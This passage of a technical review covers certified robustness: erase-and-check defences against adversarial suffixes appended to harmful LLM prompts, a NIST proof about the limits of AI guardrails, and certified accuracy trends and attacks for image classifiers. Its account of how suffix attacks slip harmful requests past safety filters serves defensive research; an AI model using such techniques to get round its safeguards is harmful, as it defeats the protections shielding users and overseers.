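For an input of n tokens, computation grows in proportion to d for suffixes, n · d for a single block, (n · d)^k for k separate blocks and n^d for scattered tokens. The scattered version, using DistilBERT on short prompts averaging 14 tokens, took 0.32 seconds for d = 2, 4.59 seconds for d = 4 and 28.11 seconds for d = 6.

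More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 611 checks would flag 46% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to classify fragments of safe prompts as safe. In suffix-only mode with d = 20, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly and the DistilBERT version 98%.

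Erase-and-check certifies against longer suffixes than a majority vote over the same shortened prompts, which can certify against at most d/2 added tokens. It can label a prompt harmful when only one shortened version is flagged, because an attacker has little reason to make a safe request look harmful. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each, but it gives no certificate.

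The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request or replaces one of its words, erasing tokens may not recover the original. The guarantee also depends on the filter's accuracy on the original requests, and the harmful and safe test prompts were easy to tell apart. A typical harmful prompt asked for a bomb-making tutorial, and a typical safe one asked for an explanation of supply and demand.

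### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof about the security of AI systems. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI ignore them, but the theorem is narrower than that.

In the preprint of the proof, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts and a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it can never verify. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

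1. For a number n and a blocked prompt x, take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for some x.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. A program could then try every blocked prompt with every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts one.
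3. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.
4. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited and that the AI system's decisions are computations. A second version covers prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, though, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so this failure is not a limitation of the checker.

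The theorem does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof. The theorem would also apply to a policy that blocked all prompts, which no prompt could evade. Nor does it contradict erase-and-check, which can catch a harmful prompt with any short suffix added without proving anything about program lengths.

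Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct such prompts. According to Help Net Security, he recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The record of broken guardrails justifies this advice even without the theorem.

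## Which quantities improved tenfold and which did not

Certifiable networks have grown about 5,000-fold since 2018, and the time and computation needed for a certificate have fallen by similar or larger factors. Certified accuracy and radii have improved much less, mostly by no more than threefold. The main exception is randomised smoothing on ImageNet, where the radius at a given accuracy grew at least fivefold.

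| Quantity | Start | Best since | Factor | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in a network with useful deterministic certificates | 397,000 | 2 billion | 5,000 | 2018–2026 |
| Numbers per input | 784 (MNIST) | 150,528 (ImageNet) | 192 | 2017–2019 |
| Time for an exact check of one image, same MNIST network | 4,598 s | 3.5 s | 1,300 | 2017 |
| Network runs to certify one ImageNet picture | 100,100 | 1 | 100,000 | 2019–2023 |
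| Proved Lipschitz bound | 792,792 | 1 | 792,792 | 2013–2018 |
| Certified error, MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 5.82% | 1.47% | 4.0 | 2017–2026 |
| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 61.4% | 81.7% | 1.3 | 2021–2026 |
| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 32.04% | 40.39% | 1.3 | 2018–2022 |
| Certified accuracy, ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1, Lipschitz-based | 14.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 2023–2026 |
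| Radius at about 46% certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1.5 | 2021–2026 |
| Radius at about 40% certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | about 4/255 | 8/255 | 2.0 | 2018–2022 |
| Radius at 59% certified accuracy, ImageNet, ℓ2, smoothing | 0.09 | at least 0.5 | at least 5.6 | 2018–2022 |

### Larger networks and cheaper proofs

The first row runs from Raghunathan and colleagues' MNIST network, which has 500 hidden neurons and about 397,000 weights, to the largest LipNeXt. The methods that reached large networks were those whose computation grows slowly with network size. According to Li and colleagues, the computation for interval bounds grows with the square of a layer's width, and that for tighter linear bounds with its cube. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the computation by four for interval bounds and by eight for linear bounds, and it squares the worst-case number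 of cases for complete verification. In their comparison, complete verifiers had reached only MNIST or CIFAR-10, interval bounds had reached TinyImageNet, and only smoothing had reached ImageNet.

The 1,300-fold speedup comes from Tjeng and colleagues, who computed tighter bounds for each neuron before running the solver, without changing the network or the answers. Researchers have since used faster verifiers on harder problems, and often still allow 1,000 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The reduction in network runs, however, comes from replacing smoothing with Lipschitz-based networks, which certify fewer ImageNet images at radius 1.

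Increasing network size alone has raised certified accuracy only slightly. By 2023 there was a version of SLL with 1.1 billion parameters, which certified 23.2% of TinyImageNet images at ℓ2 radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues certified 32.0% with a LipNeXt of 64 million parameters, about a seventeenth of the size. Doubling LipNeXt to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255, and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1.

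### Comparing radii at equal accuracy

Accuracy cannot improve tenfold once it is above 10%. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, it started at 61.4%, so even a perfect network would improve it by a factor of only 1.6. Error is a fairer measure when accuracy is high, and on this benchmark error fell from 38.6% to 18.3%, a factor of 2.1. On ImageNet at radius 1, accuracy rose by 8.2 points, which multiplied accuracy by 1.6 but reduced error by a factor of only 1.1.

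Certified accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a certified radius has no such limit, so comparing radii at similar certified accuracy is more informative. In 2021, the Cayley network certified 46.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255. In 2026, the LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 45.9% at 108/255. The radius grew by half in five years, or about 8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 28 years.

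The result depends on the accuracy level and training data chosen. AOL certified 49.0% at 108/255 in 2022, so at this level the whole increase took one year. The next table instead uses 61.4%, the accuracy that the Cayley network certified at 36/255. The other radii are estimates that assume accuracy falls linearly between the radii Hu and colleagues list.

| Network | Estimated ℓ2 radius at 61.4% certified accuracy | Factor |
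|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 36/255 | 1.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 48/255 | 1.3 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters (2026) | 65/255 | 1.8 |
| Cayley layers, with generated images (2025) | 88/255 | 2.4 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images (2026) | 92/255 | 2.6 |

Most of the growth in this table came from extra data and better training. The 2025 network still used Cayley layers, but its radius was 2.4 times that of the original. The much larger LipNeXt increased the radius by only another 5%.

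Progress was somewhat faster on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the Cayley network certified 29.2% at 36/255, and the smaller LipNeXt certified 30.5% at 72/255 without generated images. On TinyImageNet, LiResNet certified 26.2% at 36/255, and a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 25.9% at 72/255.

### The ℓ∞ norm and ImageNet

Between 2018 and 2022, the ℓ∞ radius at which CIFAR-10 networks reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% roughly doubled, from about 4/255 to 8/255. SortNet reached that accuracy at 8/255 in 2022. The 2018 radius is a rough estimate, because papers usually report only the radii 2/255 and 8/255. It comes from linear interpolation between the certified accuracies of the 2018 convex-polytope networks, which were 49.80% at 2/255 and 22.40% at 8/255 under exact verification.

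The certified accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255 has improved much less, from 32.04% with the first interval-trained networks in 2018 to 35.84% with AD-CERT in 2026. Mao and colleagues obtained 3.24 of those 3.80 points by retuning the 2018 method. The retuned method would certify 35.84% at about 7.8/255, so AD-CERT increased the radius at that accuracy by only about 2%.

The newer methods did better at small radii. The figures in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* imply that AD-CERT would certify 56% of images at a radius of roughly 3.9/255, compared with 2/255 for retuned IBP. This near-doubling of the radius is uncertain because it relies on linear interpolation between results from two separately trained networks.

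For Lipschitz-based networks on ImageNet, the growth in certified radius depends strongly on the accuracy level. LiResNet reached 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 14.2% at radius 1, while LipNeXt reached 41.2% and 22.4%. By the same straight-line estimate, the radius at 22.4% accuracy grew from 0.66 to 1, a factor of 1.5, and the radius at 35.0% grew from 0.14 to about 0.42, a factor of 3.

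Smoothing started lower. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 59% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71.1% at 0.5, so their radius at 59% must be larger than 0.5. Linear interpolation between that result and their result at radius 3.0 gives about 1.0, eleven times the 2018 figure. That is probably too high, because smoothed accuracy on ImageNet tends to fall fastest at small radii. The true factor is probably between 5.6 and 11, so this is the only radius in the first table that may have grown tenfold.

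### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant does not mean a larger radius

The proved Lipschitz bound fell from 792,792 for AlexNet to one, the largest factor in the table. This drop alone does not show that robustness improved, because the certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound. Dividing all of AlexNet's scores by 792,792 would also give it a bound of one, but it would shrink every margin by the same factor and leave the predictions and certified radii unchanged.

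The two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Brau and colleagues compared show how much of the reduction remains in practice. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, and a perturbation of about 0.07 reduced it to zero, so the margin fell at an average rate of at least 10.2/0.07, or about 146 per unit of distance. The margin can change at most √2 times as fast as the score vector, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2, or about 103.

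The other network has a constant of at most one, which is at least 103 times smaller. But its margin is also 30 times smaller, at 0.34, so the radius should grow only by a factor of about 3.4 (103/30). This matches the distances for this image, where the first network fails at 0.07 and the second is provably safe up to 0.24.

Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable. Consider two images of different classes at a distance D from each other. On the first image, its class leads the other by m₁, and on the second image the other class leads by m₂. Moving from one image to the other changes the lead by m₁ + m₂, so

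m₁ + m₂ ≤ √2 · L · D.

For two CIFAR-10 images that are 4.58 apart, the distance in Huster and colleagues' calculation, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have margins that add up to at most 6.48. If the margins are equal, each is at most 3.24, and the certified radius is at most 2.29. A network with a constant of 100 could have margins a hundred times larger, but the radius would still be at most 2.29.

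Ordinary training also rewards large margins, which a network can achieve by scaling up all its scores. A network with a margin of 10 is therefore not necessarily more robust than one with a margin of 0.3.

### Better proofs and better networks

Certified accuracy can rise when someone finds a tighter proof for the same network or trains a different one. Tjeng and colleagues later verified the convex-polytope networks exactly, which makes it possible to separate the two effects for those networks.

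| Benchmark (ℓ∞) | Original certificate | Same network, exact verifier | Best later network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.41% | 49.80% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.48% | 22.40% | 40.39% |

Better proofs account for a third of the total gain on MNIST, about a sixth on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and a twentieth at 8/255. These shares are small partly because training had already made the networks easy to certify with the original bound. A tighter proof can make a much larger difference for networks trained in other ways. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the exact verifier certified 92.79% of images at radius 0.1, where the earlier bounds had certified none.

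In randomised smoothing, when 99% of the noisy copies of an input get the same label, Cohen and colleagues' theorem certifies about four times the radius that the earlier argument from differential privacy did for the same classifier. This probably explains much of the improvement on ImageNet after 2018.

A different network may be easier to certify without being more robust. AD-CERT's student and its adversarially trained teacher had these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

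| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The estimate of zero for the teacher is based on only ten images. The student's true robust accuracy is at most 36.69%, while the teacher's may be as high as 41.99%. If AutoAttack's figure for the teacher is close to its true robust accuracy, the student is less robust than the teacher despite having far more certified robustness. On MNIST at radius 0.3, however, the student did slightly better than its teacher under attack, with 94.64% accuracy compared with 93.83%.

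The gap between the two kinds of improvement was even larger in Tsuzuku and colleagues' 2018 MNIST experiment. Their training raised the median certified radius 85-fold, but only to about 5% more than the median perturbation an attack had needed against the original network. The median distance to the nearest adversarial example may therefore have grown by as little as 5%, and most of the 85-fold increase could reflect a tighter bound.

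Exact measurements of the distance to the nearest adversarial example avoid this problem, but they exist only for small networks. In 2017, measurements with Reluplex showed that adversarial training increased this distance 4.2-fold, which was a real change in the network.

### Forecasts of robustness

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best results for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this meant accuracy under attack, so the contest did not test predictions about certificates.

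The first results came in as follows:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. The forecast for June 2022 was 70.4%, which researchers did not pass until 2023, when Wang's group reached 70.69%.

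*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a second evaluation, which covered only MATH and MMLU. The best accuracy on MATH was by then 69.6%, about ten times the 7% before the 2022 jump. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 started too high to rise tenfold, but its error also fell slowly, from 33.4% in June 2022 to about 25% with Wu and colleagues' transformer in 2025, whereas error on MATH fell from 93% to 30% in about a year.

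The forecasting site Metaculus posed a harder question, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, about attackers who need not stay inside a norm ball. The median date from 77 forecasters was 25 August 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2024 to July 2029. When that date passed, the best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified about a quarter of test images under attacks confined to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

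## What certification has delivered against real attacks

Certified defences come with proofs, but they have rarely resisted attacks better than adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the highest certified accuracy is 40.39%. The highest accuracy under attack, counting only results that later attacks have not lowered, is 74.97%. Most of this gap comes from differences in network size, architecture and training data. In comparisons that hold these fixed, adversarial training usually leads by a few percentage points, though certified training has done better on MNIST and at very large radii.

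### One architecture with and without a certificate

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* offers the closest comparison between certified and adversarially trained networks. Each certified student has the same seven-layer architecture and training images as its teacher, which was adversarially trained, and the paper tests both with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
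|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The verifier could not verify any of the ten images tested for each teacher, but ten images are too few to show that a teacher's certified accuracy is zero. Even if 26% of images were verifiable, the verifier would fail on all ten about one time in twenty.

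On the MNIST test set at radius 0.3, the certificate shows that the student is more robust than the teacher. The student's true robust accuracy is at least 93.98%, and the teacher's is at most 93.83%. On the other four benchmarks, the teacher looks more robust, but nobody has proved it.

The student's main weakness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is that it misclassifies unaltered images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's error under attack into natural error, on unaltered images, and boundary error, on images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. The teacher's error of 58.01% consists of 26.45 points of natural error and 31.56 of boundary error. The student's error of 63.31% consists of 46.31 points of natural error and 17.00 of boundary error. Certified training nearly halved the boundary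 error, but natural error rose by more than boundary error fell.

The cause seems to be the interval loss rather than learning from a teacher. When the same researchers removed that loss and used a slightly better teacher, the student reached 77.08% accuracy on clean images and 41.64% under attack.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank networks differently. With the same teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a CC-DIST network withstood AutoAttack on 69.97% of images and an AD-CERT network on 68.38%, but AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 points higher. On TinyImageNet, CC-DIST again had the higher accuracy under attack and AD-CERT the higher certified accuracy.

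### Loose proofs, weaker training and scale

These results give a rough breakdown of the distance between AD-CERT and Wu and colleagues' transformer, the best adversarially trained network.

| From | To | Difference | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT certified, 35.84% | AD-CERT attacked, 36.69% | 0.85 points | Loose or unfinished proofs, missed attacks |
| AD-CERT attacked, 36.69% | Its teacher attacked, 41.99% | 5.30 points | Certified training |
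| Teacher attacked, 41.99% | Transformer attacked, 74.97% | 32.98 points | Size, architecture and data |

A perfect verifier could add less than one point to AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Generated images may account for about half of the last step, since they raised the accuracy of a smaller version of the transformer under PGD by 17 points.

The causes overlap, because interval-based training makes it hard to use a deeper network. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that, at the start of training, the interval loss of an 18-layer residual network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of plain networks with five and seven layers. Part of the 33-point step is therefore also due to certification, though these comparisons do not show how much.

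SortNet, which uses a different architecture, already closes the smaller part of the gap. Its certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack and slightly above the 40.14% that De Palma and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network trained with ten-step PGD. SortNet is therefore at least as robust on the test images as an ordinary small network with adversarial training, though its clean accuracy is only 54.84%.

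### Certified training without the certificate

De Palma and colleagues also tested whether interval bounds could improve resistance to attack when no proof is needed. They focused mainly on single-step adversarial training, which takes less compute because it uses one attack step per image instead of five or ten. This often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. When they trained with FGSM, this happened about halfway through training at 8/255 and by the third pass through the data at 24/255.

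A one-step attack finds the worst point reliably only if the loss is nearly linear across the ball. Small interval bounds limit how far the network can depart from this. To control the bounds in deep networks, De Palma and colleagues used Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

(loss under attack)^(1−α) · (IBP loss)^α.

Suppose the loss under attack is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.01. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two, which gives about 10⁸, almost all of it from the IBP loss. Exp-IBP gives 10^0.1, or about 1.26.

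They also proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute. It removes the ReLUs, replaces each weight with its absolute value, and passes the width of the input box through the resulting network once. In the earlier two-pixel example, this gives a width of 0.8 for the lead, while interval bounds give 0.4. The penalty is cruder than IBP but pushes the weights in a similar direction.

All three methods prevented the collapse with FGSM. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after longer training. N-FGSM is a one-step attack with added noise, and Exp-IBP and ForwAbs also used it in training.

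| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| PGD, five steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, ten steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

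At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, pure interval training beat ten-step PGD training by more than the uncertainty. Interval bounds certified 16.56% of the images, a small success given that a network that always gives the same answer would score 10%. At 16/255 the difference was within the uncertainty, and on CIFAR-100 PGD training was clearly better.

The results at 8/255 depend on how carefully each method was tuned. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gowal's and Mao's groups in which interval-trained networks resisted attacks better than PGD-trained ones at this radius. Mao's group certified 35.28% with retuned IBP, so the 29.43% in the table probably understates what IBP can do. Exp-IBP did best under attack at 8/255 with a setting at which interval bounds could certify nothing, so tuning for resistance to attacks led to a different network than tuning for proofs.

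### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers that output only their final answer. They used three attacks on 200 images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. The nearest adversarial examples may be much closer than that, because an attacker who can see inside the network usually finds smaller perturbations.

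More noise increased the certified radii without making the classifiers much harder to attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 12% of its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.15. A version trained on noisy images lost a similar amount at σ = 0.25 and had larger certified radii, but it was no more robust to the attacks. Against one of them, it did worse than a ResNet-50 with no smoothing.

With a linear classifier, a certificate can grow without any gain in robustness. The boundary is flat, so exactly half the noisy copies of a point on it fall on each side, and the majority vote changes at the same place as before smoothing. Smoothing therefore provides a certified radius but doesn't move the nearest adversarial example. If the boundary is curved, smoothing can move it towards the image or away from it. For one ImageNet picture, Maho and colleagues searched in the direction of an adversarial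 example for the base network and found the smoothed boundary about 4.0 further out. An attack on the smoothed classifier itself could still find a closer adversarial example in another direction.

The classifiers resisted all three attacks better when they used fewer noisy copies. With few copies, the answer near the decision boundary varies from one query to the next, which disrupts attacks that locate the boundary by repeatedly halving a distance. Certifying a large radius, however, requires many copies.

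Randomness of this kind is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a borderline image gets the wrong answer one time in ten, submitting it twenty times gives an 88% chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared ordinary smoothing with a version that adds the same noise patterns to every image. Under PGD, the two had the same accuracy once they used about five noisy copies of each image. Against this attack, the benefit of smoothing came from averaging over nearby points, and fresh randomness added nothing.

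### Attacks on 1-Lipschitz networks and hybrids

In Tsuzuku and colleagues' 2018 test, Lipschitz-margin training did much better under attack than ordinary training, but the ordinary network had no adversarial training.

For the best recent networks, the certificate limits what any attack can achieve at small radii. The largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 must score between 81.7% and 92.7% under every attack of ℓ2 size 36/255. At 108/255 the range widens to between 55.8% and 92.7%, and the certificate no longer predicts the outcome of an attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses certified accuracy as a conservative stand-in for the true robustness of such networks.

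Adversarially trained networks have much higher measured accuracy at larger ℓ2 radii. Bunzel reports that the 20 networks RobustBench lists at radius 0.5 average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. The LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, so it certifies at most 55.8% at 0.5. The 20-point difference includes both any real difference in robustness and the slack in LipNeXt's certificate.

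*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz limits with randomness. Its design, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel branches. Each branch has a core with a Lipschitz constant of one. The branch multiplies the core's output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the unmasked output.

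On chest X-rays at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, HyCAS kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training and 72.8% for a leading form of smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, it has a reported certified accuracy of 56.7%, about five percentage points above the best competitor in the comparison.

The certified figures are doubtful, however. Adding a masked copy of the output can double the distance between two inputs, so each block can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. The constants of successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks could have a constant of 1,024, but Dhar and colleagues conclude that a whole stack has a constant of at most 2. The certified radius they derive, a quarter of the margin, is therefore not proved for a deep network. Some of the results seem to depend on this radius. HyCAS reportedly certifies 8.52% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25,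 where ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

This error does not affect the measured accuracy under attack. But random masks can also mislead gradient attacks. On the X-rays, HyCAS's 2.4-point lead over the next-best defence is about the same size as the standard deviation of either result.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which the two conflict. Each example belongs to class 1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. There are also thousands of weak features, which vary widely but have means slightly shifted towards the class. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03 in each, averaging them identifies the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06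 can shift the means of all the weak features towards the wrong class.

They proved that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy. Counting 1,000 examples shows why:

1. On 50 of them, the strong feature indicates the wrong class.
2. A clean accuracy of 99% allows only ten errors, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least 40 of these 50.
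3. On the other 950, the attacker reverses the weak features. These examples now look just like clean ones from the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
4. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least 80% of the 950 and gets at most 190 right.

Using only the strong feature would give 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the problem.

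Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that classes of real images are well separated. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. On MNIST it was 0.737, and on SVHN it was 0.094 after they set aside three faulty examples.

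Like Huster and colleagues before them, they concluded that well-separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

Mangal and colleagues object that the classes in the 2018 example overlap, so two identical inputs can have different correct labels. The idea of an adversarial example only makes sense if the correct label is stable. They also cite a 2023 proof by Klas Leino that, for separated classes, there is an accurate, robust function with an exact Lipschitz certificate at every point. Certification therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy either, though a ReLU network needs extra capacity to approximate that function.

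These proofs show that good classifiers exist, but they don't show that anyone can train them. The nearest-image classifier would need every possible image of each class. Distances within a dataset are also weak evidence about images that an attacker creates, as the altered MNIST digits and invalid CIFAR-10 images described earlier show.

Benchmark experiments mostly support Yang and colleagues, who found that robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap and improved accuracy with and without attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also concludes that robust classifiers that generalise are hard but not impossible to learn, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. Among the leading adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy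 and accuracy under attack both rose between 2017 and 2025, so better training and more data can improve both at once.

In practice, adversarial training still tends to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. Only two of the adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

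### Use in practice

In 2023 Mangal and colleagues, who support research on certification, wrote that few practitioners had adopted certified defences and that many knowingly deployed vulnerable models. They estimated that researchers would have written more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024.

This is partly because norm balls fit many real attacks poorly. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses and road-sign classifiers with stickers on stop signs. These changes are visible and can be too large to fall inside a small ball. The ball also includes changes that someone holding an object in front of a camera could not make, because that person does not control every pixel.

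A classifier is also usually one part of a larger system, and Mangal and colleagues describe the effect of its robustness on that system as relatively unexplored. They cite early work on vision-based control in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. A certificate could therefore help determine when to rely on the network's output, even when there is no attacker.

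Lower clean accuracy is another obstacle. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss as insurance but find a model with a ten-point loss unusable. At 8/255, the clean accuracy of AD-CERT's student is almost twenty points below its teacher's, and the teacher is already less accurate than an ordinary network.

Industrial interest is easier to find in verification than in certified defence. Katz and colleagues checked prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance in 2017, and Continental presented its own verifiers in 2026. Both projects aim to find errors in a network before anyone relies on it, and neither is evidence that a certified classifier has stopped an attack on a deployed product.
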